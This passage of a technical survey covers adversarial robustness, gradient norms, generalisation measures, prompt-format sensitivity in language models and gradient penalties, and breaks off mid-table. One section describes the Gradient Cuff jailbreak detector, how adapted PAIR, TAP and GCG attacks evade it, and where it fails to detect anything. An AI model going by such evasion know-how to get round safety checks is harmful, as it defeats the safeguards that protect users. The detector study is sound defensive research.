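With m = 1 this is the random-noise result, and with m = d it is the ordinary attack. In the 10,000-input example, where the boundary is at a distance of 1, a perturbation in a single random direction needs a length of the order of 100 to reach it. If an attacker controls 100 random dimensions, or 1% of the total, a length of about 10 is enough. A mostly random perturbation can therefore still be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

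For nonlinear classifiers, the result depends on how curved the boundary is. Let r now be the distance to the boundary. A perturbation in the subspace travels about √(d/m)·r, nearly parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a surface of curvature κ bends by roughly κ(d/m)r²/2. The linear result survives only if this is small compared with r, so κr must be small compared with m/d. The theorem's exact condition is

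κr ≤ 0.2m / (ζd),

where ζ is close to 1 when m is at least a few hundred. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, measured at the point where the boundary bends most.

When m/d = 1/100, this condition requires the ball's radius to be at least 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary. For a single random direction in 10,000 dimensions, the radius must be at least 50,000 times that distance, and in practice much more, because ζ is large when m = 1.

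The prediction nevertheless held up well in four convolutional networks, two of them trained on ImageNet. Fawzi and colleagues compared the smallest perturbation they could find in a random subspace with the predicted one, using 1,000 images per network. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with a hundredth to a quarter of the dimensions. They could not measure the curvature in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices showed nearly flat boundaries except where several classes met. In one demonstration, an imperceptible pattern made only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", repeated at various positions and sizes, changed a network's decision.

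### Accuracy under noise and accuracy under attack

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared robustness to noise and attacks across 229 models, seven data sets and ten network designs. They define probabilistic robustness as the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. Their strictest attack test is AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

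The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. In the noise tests, each pixel value changes by a random amount up to the radius, and the noise columns give the average share of noise draws for which the network still classifies an image correctly, counting only images it classified correctly without noise. Adversarial training means training on attacked images and regenerating them as the network changes. The attack here is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps to increase the loss while keeping the perturbation within the size limit.

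| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under noise, radius 0.03 | Correct under noise, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The standard network almost always keeps its correct decisions under noise of radius 0.03, but AutoAttack defeats it on every image. Training with noise makes the network more robust to noise but doesn't improve its accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training improves both, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise comes "for free" with it.

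That conclusion depends partly on the denominator, because the noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is 11 percentage points lower. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. At radius 0.03, this share is 93% for the noise-trained network, 93% for the standard one and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At radius 0.12, the figures are 66%, 45% and 80%. Adversarial training therefore reduces the number of correct answers under mild noise, but gives the most of the three under strong noise.

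Networks can also handle common image corruptions much better than attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and weather effects. As the researchers narrowed a bottleneck inside the network, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy fell too. Accuracy under attack was low at every width.

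### How much an attack raises the loss

For small perturbations, the input gradient predicts the effect of both noise and attacks. The dual-norm rule for scores also applies to the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state in a lemma that if g is the gradient of the loss at an input, the best attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of g. For an l∞ attack, this is ε times the l1 norm of g.

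If every pixel instead changes by ε with a random sign, the average first-order change in the loss is zero and its standard deviation is ε times the l2 norm of g. The worst-case change is ε times the l1 norm, so it exceeds this standard deviation by a factor equal to the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm. The ratio is largest, at √d, when all the slopes have the same size, as in the linear example. If the loss depended on a single pixel, the ratio would be 1, and half the time a random sign would raise the loss as much as an attack.

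The first-order formula can be badly wrong for larger attacks, even when the score is exactly linear. In the 10,000-input example, suppose the first class is correct, so the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. The table compares the rise in loss that the formula predicts with the true rise.

| Largest change per pixel | Predicted rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% of the pixel range | 0.0215 | 0.0222 |
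| 0.5% | 0.134 | 0.161 |
| 8/255, or 3.1% | 0.84 | 1.94 |

The formula underestimates the rise because the loss gets steeper as the score falls.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the two smaller sizes in their experiments, so their evidence for the linear approximation covers attacks 6 to 39 times smaller than the usual 8/255. At an attack size of 0.5%, they compared convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, some with gradient penalties and others on attacked images. Adversarial vulnerability rose with the average gradient norm along almost the same curve for every method. Replacing the PGD attack with a single-step attack or DeepFool changed the measured vulnerability but hardly changed the shape of the curve.

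In these experiments, the gradient norm was better at ranking networks by vulnerability than at predicting how much damage an attack would do. In networks for 256 × 256 images, the average slope of the loss between an image and its attacked version was about twice the slope at the image itself, so the formula predicted only about half of the true rise in loss, even for attacks of 0.08%.

### Growth with input size

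The earlier result that vulnerability grows like √d comes from counting paths through an untrained network. The slope of a score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLU units are active, and zero otherwise.

Standard initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. Because different weights are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish when the sum is squared and averaged. Each step along a path then contributes a factor of 2/n from the weight and a factor of ½ from the chance that the unit is active, which multiply to 1/n.

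Consider a random walk that starts at the score and repeatedly steps back to a randomly chosen input of the current unit. The product of these factors along a path is the probability that the walk follows that path, so the average squared slope for a pixel is the probability that the walk ends at that pixel. The walk must end at one of the d pixels, so these probabilities sum to 1 and average 1/d. A typical slope is therefore about 1/√d, whatever the depth of the network.

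The l2 norm of the gradient is then about 1 for any input dimension d, while its l1 norm is about √d. Random noise with a fixed size per pixel therefore has about the same effect on large and small images, but the effect of an l∞ attack of fixed size grows like √d.

The proof assumes that each ReLU unit is active half the time, independently of the weights, and that all pixels have similar paths to the output. It doesn't cover residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that many modern networks use. The theory also predicts that average pooling, which replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean, makes the gradients smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that trained networks with average pooling were more robust, though less so than the theory predicted.

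Training changes the weights, so the proof does not apply to trained networks. To test whether the growth persisted after training, the same researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. On test images, the average l1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy on unperturbed images had begun to fall.

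Copying pixels adds no information, so this experiment isolates the effect of dimension, but the resulting images are unnatural. Repeating it with ImageNet photographs shrunk to several sizes gave almost the same dependence on dimension.

Vulnerability also changed during training. For the 256-pixel images, the loss on test images began to rise after about 40 to 50 passes through the training data, although the error rate kept falling. Gradient norms and vulnerability rose with the loss, so the last gains in accuracy came with a large drop in robustness. Gradients on the training images fell meanwhile, so measuring sensitivity on those images would have missed the increase.

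### A theorem for random convolutional networks

The path-counting result describes slopes at a single input. It doesn't prove that a decision flips nearby, because a slope could flatten out before the score reaches zero. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Amit Daniely and Idan Mehalel, gives such a proof for two-class convolutional networks with random weights. If every entry of the input x has absolute value at most 1, then a single gradient step flips the decision with probability at least 0.95. The step's l2 length is bounded by a constant that doesn't grow with the input dimension d.

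When most entries of x are well away from zero, ‖x‖ is of order √d, so the perturbation is of order ‖x‖/√d. No general result could shorten this distance by more than a constant factor, because even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of this size.

The proof turns the margin argument around. A limit on how steep the score can be guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary, whereas a guarantee that it is steep enough gives a maximum distance. The proof establishes three facts, each with high probability:

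1. The score at x is at most some constant a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at x has an l2 norm of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope is therefore at least 2C/3 everywhere in that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign. A single straight step is also enough, by a further argument.

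The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a limit on how the number of channels varies from layer to layer, standard random weights and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but includes its smooth variants. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), an earlier paper by Daniely, assumed no limit on width, but its perturbations were larger and it gave no method for finding them.

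An untrained network's decisions are arbitrary, so a flipped decision here is not necessarily an error. The theorem shows that the architecture and the usual initial weights place the boundary close to most inputs before training. Experiments are needed to determine whether training moves it far enough away.

### Is the data or the network responsible?

Another proposed explanation for adversarial examples is the geometry of the data. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half the space, a property called concentration of measure. If images of each class were spread smoothly over such a space, almost all of them would lie near a decision boundary, whatever classifier was used.

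In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated images. They fitted a box around the images of each class and expressed its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space. With volumes this small, a leading theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The estimates are rough, because the researchers had to add rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies of their images to have enough for the calculation.

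Attacks still became easier at higher resolution. The researchers trained 192 networks, each at one of four resolutions, and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to flip 90% of correct decisions. In one network for the seed photographs, this mean squared change fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 × 64 to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 × 400. Its square root, the typical change per pixel, fell by a factor of about 3.2. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total l2 length of the perturbation roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29. The attacks were harder to see, although the decision boundary was no closer in l2 distance.

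This network also resizes every image to 224 × 224. An attacker who starts from a 64 × 64 image can change only 12,288 values, which resizing turns into the network's 150,528 inputs, so some of the difference may come from that restriction. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the overall trend comes from the data's geometry or from the networks.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) look instead at the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that this set varies in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real images of a class vary in about 20. They argue that such a large set must pass close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy.

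Their calculation supports the direction of this argument better than its scale. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, raising the set's dimension reduces its squared distance to a random point from about 500 to about 50. The remaining distance is about 7, whereas an l∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of at most 1.7. The correlation across networks also doesn't show which property causes the other, since adversarial training could change both.

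### Gradient norms in standard and robust models

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured loss gradients on 10,000 ImageNet photographs for publicly available models. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and Swin-B and Swin-L are vision transformers. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The last two columns divide the photographs by whether the model still classified them correctly after a ten-step PGD attack.

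| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean l1 gradient norm | Mean norm, still correct | Mean norm, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.35% | 0% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 57 | 12 | 87 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 84.84% | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37 | 11 | 76 |
| Swin-L | Standard | 86.13% | 0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
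| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 34 | 7 | 76 |

The adversarially trained models have gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller than the standard models of the same design. This is expected from the first-order formula, because a model is easy to attack in any direction in which its loss rises steeply.

The formula is a linear approximation, and it is unlikely to hold over the large rises in loss that it predicts for the standard models. For the standard Swin-B, multiplying the gradient norm of 3,892 by 4/255 gives a predicted rise of 61, which would leave the correct class with a probability below 10⁻²⁶. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the predicted rise is 0.59.

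The comparison doesn't establish that the smaller gradients cause the robustness, because adversarial training changes the whole network, including its margins. Rescaling a standard model's scores could also shrink its loss gradients without changing any decision. The three standard models all have a robust accuracy of zero, even though their gradient norms range from 2,408 to 3,892.

The split by attack outcome is weaker evidence than it seems, because the "wrong" group must include photographs that the model misclassified before any attack. Otherwise, weighting the last two columns by the share of photographs in each group would not reproduce the overall means. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, photographs misclassified before the attack make up more than half of the group. The loss gradient tends to be large on such photographs, so much of the difference between the groups may reflect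 mistakes the model makes without an attack.

The PGD attack on the standard ResNet-50 failed on only about 25 of the 10,000 photographs, and the average gradient norm for those photographs was 0.030. AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to zero, so even these tiny gradients did not indicate stable decisions.

Among robust models, a smaller average gradient doesn't always mean greater robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B with a penalty on its gradient norm. Its mean gradient was slightly smaller than that of an adversarially trained Swin-B, but its robust accuracy was lower, at about 52% compared with 56%.

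## What measured sensitivity predicts about errors

Most sensitivity measurements don't need correct labels, so they could be an easy way to judge a finished model or flag individual doubtful answers. This only works if sensitivity is related to errors on ordinary inputs. Among image classifiers, less sensitive networks make fewer errors in some comparisons and more in others.

### Sensitivity and the generalisation gap

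Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the width from 1 to 65,536 units, the depth from 2 to 65 layers, and many other settings. They kept only the networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100. Among these, networks with a larger average Jacobian norm on test images had a larger generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. They show this in scatter plots and don't report a correlation coefficient.

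Parameter count and training loss, though more obvious indicators, did not predict how well a network generalised. The network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data, and its training loss was far higher than that of many networks that generalised worse.

The researchers also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Four changes each reduced both the gap and the Jacobian norm: using correct labels instead of random ones, adding shifted and flipped copies of the images, using ReLU units instead of units that level off, and training on small batches instead of the whole data set.

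Keeping only networks that fit their training data matters for these results, because a useless classifier that gives every image the same label has a Jacobian norm of zero and no generalisation gap.

A network's sensitivity to random images is a poor guide to its sensitivity to real ones. In the MNIST networks where Novak and colleagues found fewer kinks near training digits, the Jacobian norm also fell sharply near those digits but stayed roughly constant along random paths.

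### Why sensitivity could track test loss

Forouzesh and colleagues explain the relationship between sensitivity and error through variance. Networks with the same design, trained from different random initial weights, give somewhat different predictions for the same test image. Their expected squared error is the sum of the error of the average prediction (bias), the spread around that average (variance) and any noise in the labels. They argue that networks with almost no training loss have little bias, so variance makes up most of their test error.

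In a simple model of a network with random weights, each layer multiplies the variance of a signal by some factor and multiplies the variance of added noise by the same factor. Measuring how much the network amplifies noise therefore also shows how widely its outputs would spread over different random weights. This leads to the approximation

L ≈ √( (K − 1)/(2K) · S · σₓ²/σ_ε² ),

where L is the test loss, K is the number of classes, S is the variance of the change in the scores, and σₓ² and σ_ε² are the mean squared values of the inputs and the noise. With ten classes and noise a tenth as large as the inputs, S = 0.01 gives a predicted loss of 0.67. Quadrupling S doubles the prediction.

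Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, and Forouzesh and colleagues call the approximation crude. Even so, the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss had a correlation of 0.97 across a range of popular convolutional designs. This is much higher than the 0.648 they found when comparing scores and probabilities, but it comes from a broader range of networks and from averages over ten training runs, both of which tend to raise a correlation.

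Sensitivity before training also predicted test loss after training, but only for networks with a simple initialisation and no regularisation such as dropout. Standard initialisation methods give networks of different widths the same initial sensitivity, so it cannot predict differences in their test loss.

### Response curves and the 2020 contest

In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest to find robust and general measures that accurately predict how well models generalise, as the organisers explain in *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021). *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) reports that the contest used 550 image classifiers in eight groups, all with a training accuracy of at least 99%, and that entrants had to rank the networks in each group by generalisation gap, using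 the networks and their training data.

The score ran from 0 to 100 and measured how much information an entry gave about which of two networks had the larger gap, beyond what their training settings already gave. The organisers calculated this for every pair of settings, such as depth and learning rate, and kept the lowest value, so that an entry was less likely to score well by accidental correlation.

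*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning method. It blends pairs of training images from the same class in equal parts and measures the network's accuracy on the blends. It multiplies a score based on this accuracy by a measure of how well the classes form separate clusters inside the network.

In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) used the same 550 networks after the contest to test whether a range of blends was more informative. They replaced a training image x with (1 − α)x + αx′, where x′ is another image, and plotted accuracy as α rose from 0 to 0.5. They summarised the curve with a "Gi-score", named after the Gini coefficient of income inequality. To calculate it, they plotted the area under the response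 curve up to each α, did the same for an ideal network that is always correct, and divided the area between the two new curves by the area under the ideal one.

Suppose one network's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 80% as α rises to 0.5, while another's falls to 80% almost at once and stays there. A test at α = 0.5 alone gives 80% for both. The Gi-score is 0.07 for the first network and 0.20 for the second, so it distinguishes a gradual loss of accuracy from a sudden one.

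With blends of images from the same class, the Gi-score averaged 21.4 on the contest's scale, the same as the winning entry, which also used clustering. Accuracy at α = 0.5 alone averaged 17.5, and combining it with the Gi-score raised the average to 23.6. But results ranged from below 1 for one group of CIFAR-10 networks to 42 for a group trained on photographs of flowers.

These blends are large perturbations, and they use information about which images belong together. Schiff and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise, which was less predictive.

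Mouton doubts that the scores of methods developed after the contest are reliable. The contest kept four groups of networks hidden to test whether entries worked on new data, but later researchers had access to all eight groups and did not report keeping any aside. This matters because the contest's runner-up, which measured accuracy on cropped, flipped and recoloured images, scored 76% lower on the hidden groups than on the development groups.

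In his own experiments, Mouton found that the distance from an image to the decision boundary was often only weakly related to test accuracy. The relationship was stronger when he measured the distance only along the directions in which the training images vary most. This suggests that the direction of a perturbation matters as much as the size of the response.

### Better classifiers that respond more to noise

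Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared the effects of noise and smooth deformations. A diffeomorphism is a smooth, reversible deformation, like stretching a picture printed on rubber. They generated random diffeomorphisms that moved each pixel by about one pixel's width, with neighbouring pixels moving together. They also added random noise that changed the pixel values by the same l2 distance as the deformations did.

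They divided the average squared output change by the average squared difference between the outputs for two unrelated test images, which gives D for deformations and G for noise. Their main measure is the ratio R = D/G. A value of 1 means the network responds equally to both, and 0.01 means its squared response to deformations is one hundredth of its squared response to noise.

Before training, R was close to 1 for every design. After training, it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern convolutional networks, but stayed near 1 or rose above it for fully connected networks. Across 15 designs trained on CIFAR-10, test error was roughly 0.2√R, and the correlation between log test error and log R was 0.97. With D alone in place of R, the correlation was 0.62.

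For noise alone, the relationship was the reverse of the one Novak and colleagues found. Networks that responded more to noise made fewer errors, and test error had a correlation of 0.85 with 1/G. The direction was the same on four other data sets, though the correlation was weak on two sets of digits. Training on more images also made networks more sensitive to noise. D alone predicted error slightly better than R on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

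Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate classifier needs steep slopes near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input should change the label. A network that has become insensitive to deformations can learn where to put these slopes from a few examples on either side of the boundary, and it then applies them along the whole boundary. Its errors fall while its average response to noise rises.

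A small example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the correct label depends only on the first of two input coordinates, and compare three networks:

| Network | Gradient of the score | Sensitivity (l2 norm) | Share of squared gradient on the irrelevant coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 8) | 8.5 | 88% |
| B | (3, 4) | 5 | 64% |
| C | (6, 0) | 6 | 0% |

Network B is less sensitive than A and makes fewer errors, because it responds less to the irrelevant coordinate. Network C is more sensitive than B but makes even fewer errors, because it responds only to the coordinate that matters. Novak and colleagues compared fully connected networks, which do not learn to ignore deformations, so their comparisons were probably more like the one between A and B. Petrini and colleagues compared designs that differ greatly in what they learn to ignore.

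The two groups also measured different quantities. Novak and colleagues used the slopes of the probabilities, which are almost zero wherever a network is confident. A more accurate network that is confident about more test images can therefore have a small Jacobian norm even if its scores change steeply with the input.

Dividing by the spread of the outputs can also reverse which of two networks ranks as more sensitive. Suppose noise changes one network's outputs by a mean squared difference of 1, and its outputs for unrelated images differ by 100, so G is 0.01. If the figures for a second network are 0.5 and 10, it responds half as much to noise, but its G is 0.05, five times as large. This may help explain why Forouzesh and colleagues, who did not divide by the spread, found that less sensitive convolutional networks had lower test loss.

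Sensitivity to noise is most useful for comparing similar networks that fit the same training data, and is much less reliable for comparing networks with different designs.

### Rewordings and prompt formats

A prompt cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. A language model reads it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes one token. Even an edit this small can reverse the meaning of a sentence, for example by adding "not". The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a researcher can shift these numbers slightly. But the shifted numbers usually match no token, so no user could type the perturbed prompt.

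Researchers therefore use rewordings, changes of format or shifts in the embeddings. Rewordings and format changes have no obvious distance to divide by, so for these they measure how much the results vary over a set of prompts that should all mean the same thing.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the format of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label and the numbering of options, and kept the wording and worked examples the same. For each model and task, they calculated the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

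"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested open models such as LLaMA-2 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random prompt formats per task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was 76. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

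Format could also change which model looked better. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with a different format. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of results over several formats.

These models are now several generations old. Some of the measured sensitivity may also come from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares fixed scoring rules with a second language model that judges whether each answer is right. A rule that requires "Answer: B" will reject "The correct option is B", so a prompt that changes how a correct answer is phrased can lower the score. With the model as judge, average accuracy rose and results varied much less between prompts. Well-designed rules also gave stable results. On newly proposed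 benchmarks, the rankings across 12 prompt templates had a correlation of 0.81.

Rigid answer extraction cannot explain all of the earlier findings. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other valid options, without extracting answers from generated text. When they matched the generated text instead, the spreads were larger, which fits the argument that strict matching adds to the apparent sensitivity.

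Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, for example if a new format corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. Measuring decision stability therefore requires comparing the answers to each question across formats.

### Sensitivity at a single input

Novak and colleagues tested whether the Jacobian norm could predict errors on individual images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

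This happens because softmax probabilities barely change under small input perturbations when the network is confident, whether its answer is right or wrong. High sensitivity can therefore indicate low confidence, but there is no evidence in a low value that the answer is correct.

Detectors of adversarial inputs use the same kind of measurement. They perturb an input several times, measure how much the output changes and flag the input if the change is unusual. The operator uses harmless inputs to set the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. This can work partly because many attacks stop as soon as the decision changes, which leaves the input close to the decision boundary.

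Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, apply this idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer a request that it should refuse. Their method estimates the probability that the model will not refuse a prompt, which they call the refusal loss. It has two steps:

1. Generate ten responses to the prompt and look for stock phrases of refusal. If more than half of the responses are refusals, reject the prompt.
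2. Otherwise, shift all the token embeddings in a random direction, generate ten more responses and see how the share of refusals changes. Repeat this for ten directions, combine the finite differences into an estimated gradient, and reject the prompt if its norm exceeds the threshold.

This is a zeroth-order estimate, meaning that it uses only outputs. Derivatives are unavailable because generating text and searching it for phrases are not smooth operations. A prompt that reaches the second step requires 110 responses, although generating them in batches reduces the extra time.

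Hu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models from 2023, with 100 harmful requests disguised by six kinds of jailbreak and 100 harmless prompts. The detection rates are averages over the six kinds.

| Model | Detected, first step only | False alarms, first step only | Detected, both steps | False alarms, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% | 1.2% | 88.3% | 2.2% |
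| Vicuna-7B | 29.6% | 0.8% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The gradient step greatly improves detection, especially for Vicuna, which seldom refuses jailbreak prompts by itself. But if jailbreaks are rare, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, Vicuna's rates imply about 34 false alarms per 1,000 prompts and less than one correct detection.

The estimated gradient is also noisy. With ten responses, the refusal rate can only change in increments of 0.1, and the method divides each change by a step size of 0.02, so one extra refusal changes the estimated slope by 5. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time at random, the estimate will usually be large even if the embedding shifts have no effect. The detector may partly be finding prompts that the model refuses only some of the time, rather than prompts where the refusal rate changes steeply. A large estimate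 is therefore not good evidence of a steep slope, although this need not make the detector worse.

Detection is harder when the attacker knows about the detector. Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks to evade their method. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, use another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, while GCG searches for a string of characters to add to it. The table shows the share of attacks the detector rejected.

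| Attack | LLaMA-2, ordinary attack | LLaMA-2, adapted attack | Vicuna, ordinary attack | Vicuna, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Most of the rates hardly change, but the adapted PAIR attack cuts detection on Vicuna by about half. The detector's designers built these attacks themselves, so a determined outsider might find stronger ones. The method cannot detect an attack if the model complies in every sampled response, with and without the embedding shifts, because the estimated gradient is then exactly zero.

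## Penalising the input gradient

A gradient penalty is an extra term in the training objective that grows with the slope of the loss at each training input. Write ℓ(x) for the loss on an input x with its correct label, g for the gradient of ℓ with respect to x, and ‖g‖_* for the dual norm of that gradient. Training then minimises the average over the training data of

ℓ(x) + λ‖g‖_*.

The weight λ sets the balance between a low loss and a small input gradient. The norm ‖g‖_* is the l1 norm of the gradient if the network has to resist l∞ perturbations, and the l2 norm if it has to resist l2 perturbations.

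Many versions square the norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the choice to different assumptions about the attacker. An attacker with a fixed budget ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖_*, which gives the plain norm. Suppose instead that the attacker can choose any perturbation size r, but maximises the increase in loss minus r²/(2δ), where δ is a constant. This difference, r‖g‖_* − r²/(2δ), is largest at r = δ‖g‖_*, where it equals δ‖g‖_*²/2, which gives the squared norm. Squaring concentrates the penalty on the inputs with the largest gradients, since an image with ten times the gradient norm adds a hundred times as much to the objective.

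### Double backpropagation

Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, to find how the loss changes with each weight. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation differentiates twice:

1. Run the network on x and compute ℓ(x).
2. Work backwards from the loss to the input to get g, recording every operation on the way.
3. Compute the penalty from g and add it to the loss.
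4. Work backwards from this total to the weights, through the recorded backward pass as well as the original run.
5. Update the weights.

Step 4 is unusual because it involves second derivatives of the loss. If the penalty is ½‖g‖₂², its derivative with respect to a weight w is the sum over all pixels of gᵢ × ∂gᵢ/∂w. Each ∂gᵢ/∂w is the loss differentiated once with respect to a pixel and once with respect to a weight. A network with 10 million weights and 150,528 inputs has about 1.5 trillion of these second derivatives. The second backward pass computes only their weighted sum for each weight, so the computer never has to store them all, but it must keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass in memory.

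Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed training on Swin-B, the vision transformer in their gradient measurements. A batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 seconds with a gradient penalty and 2.94 seconds with adversarial training that used three PGD steps. Training with the penalty takes about two and a half times as long as ordinary training and 63% as long as this form of adversarial training.

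### Penalising the whole Jacobian

If p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, then g = Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the Jacobian of the scores. As with two classes, g is almost zero on images that the network classifies correctly with near certainty, however steeply the scores change. A penalty on ‖J‖_F², the sum of the squared slopes of all the scores, still acts on such images and doesn't need labels. But it also penalises slopes that all the scores share, which cannot change a decision.

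The obvious way to compute ‖J‖_F² takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced these with a random projection. They draw a random unit vector v with one entry per class, multiply each score by its entry, add the products and differentiate this single number with respect to the input. The result is vᵀJ, and

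‖J‖_F² = C × (average of ‖vᵀJ‖² over random v).

The argument is the same as for random input directions, except that v now lies in the space of the C scores, so the factor is C instead of the number of pixels.

One random vector gives a noisy estimate. Hoffman and colleagues show that for C classes, the estimate's variance divided by the square of its mean is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). With ten classes this is 1.5, so the standard deviation can be as much as 122% of the true value. But training averages the penalty over a batch, and for 100 images with similar norms the error falls to about 12%. On MNIST, networks trained with one projection per image had nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as those trained with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

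*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used the same projection and also found no loss of accuracy. In its MNIST comparison, penalising the Jacobian of the scores worked slightly better than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities.

Hoffman and colleagues compared the penalty to weight decay, which penalises large weights, and to dropout, which switches off random units during training.

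| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
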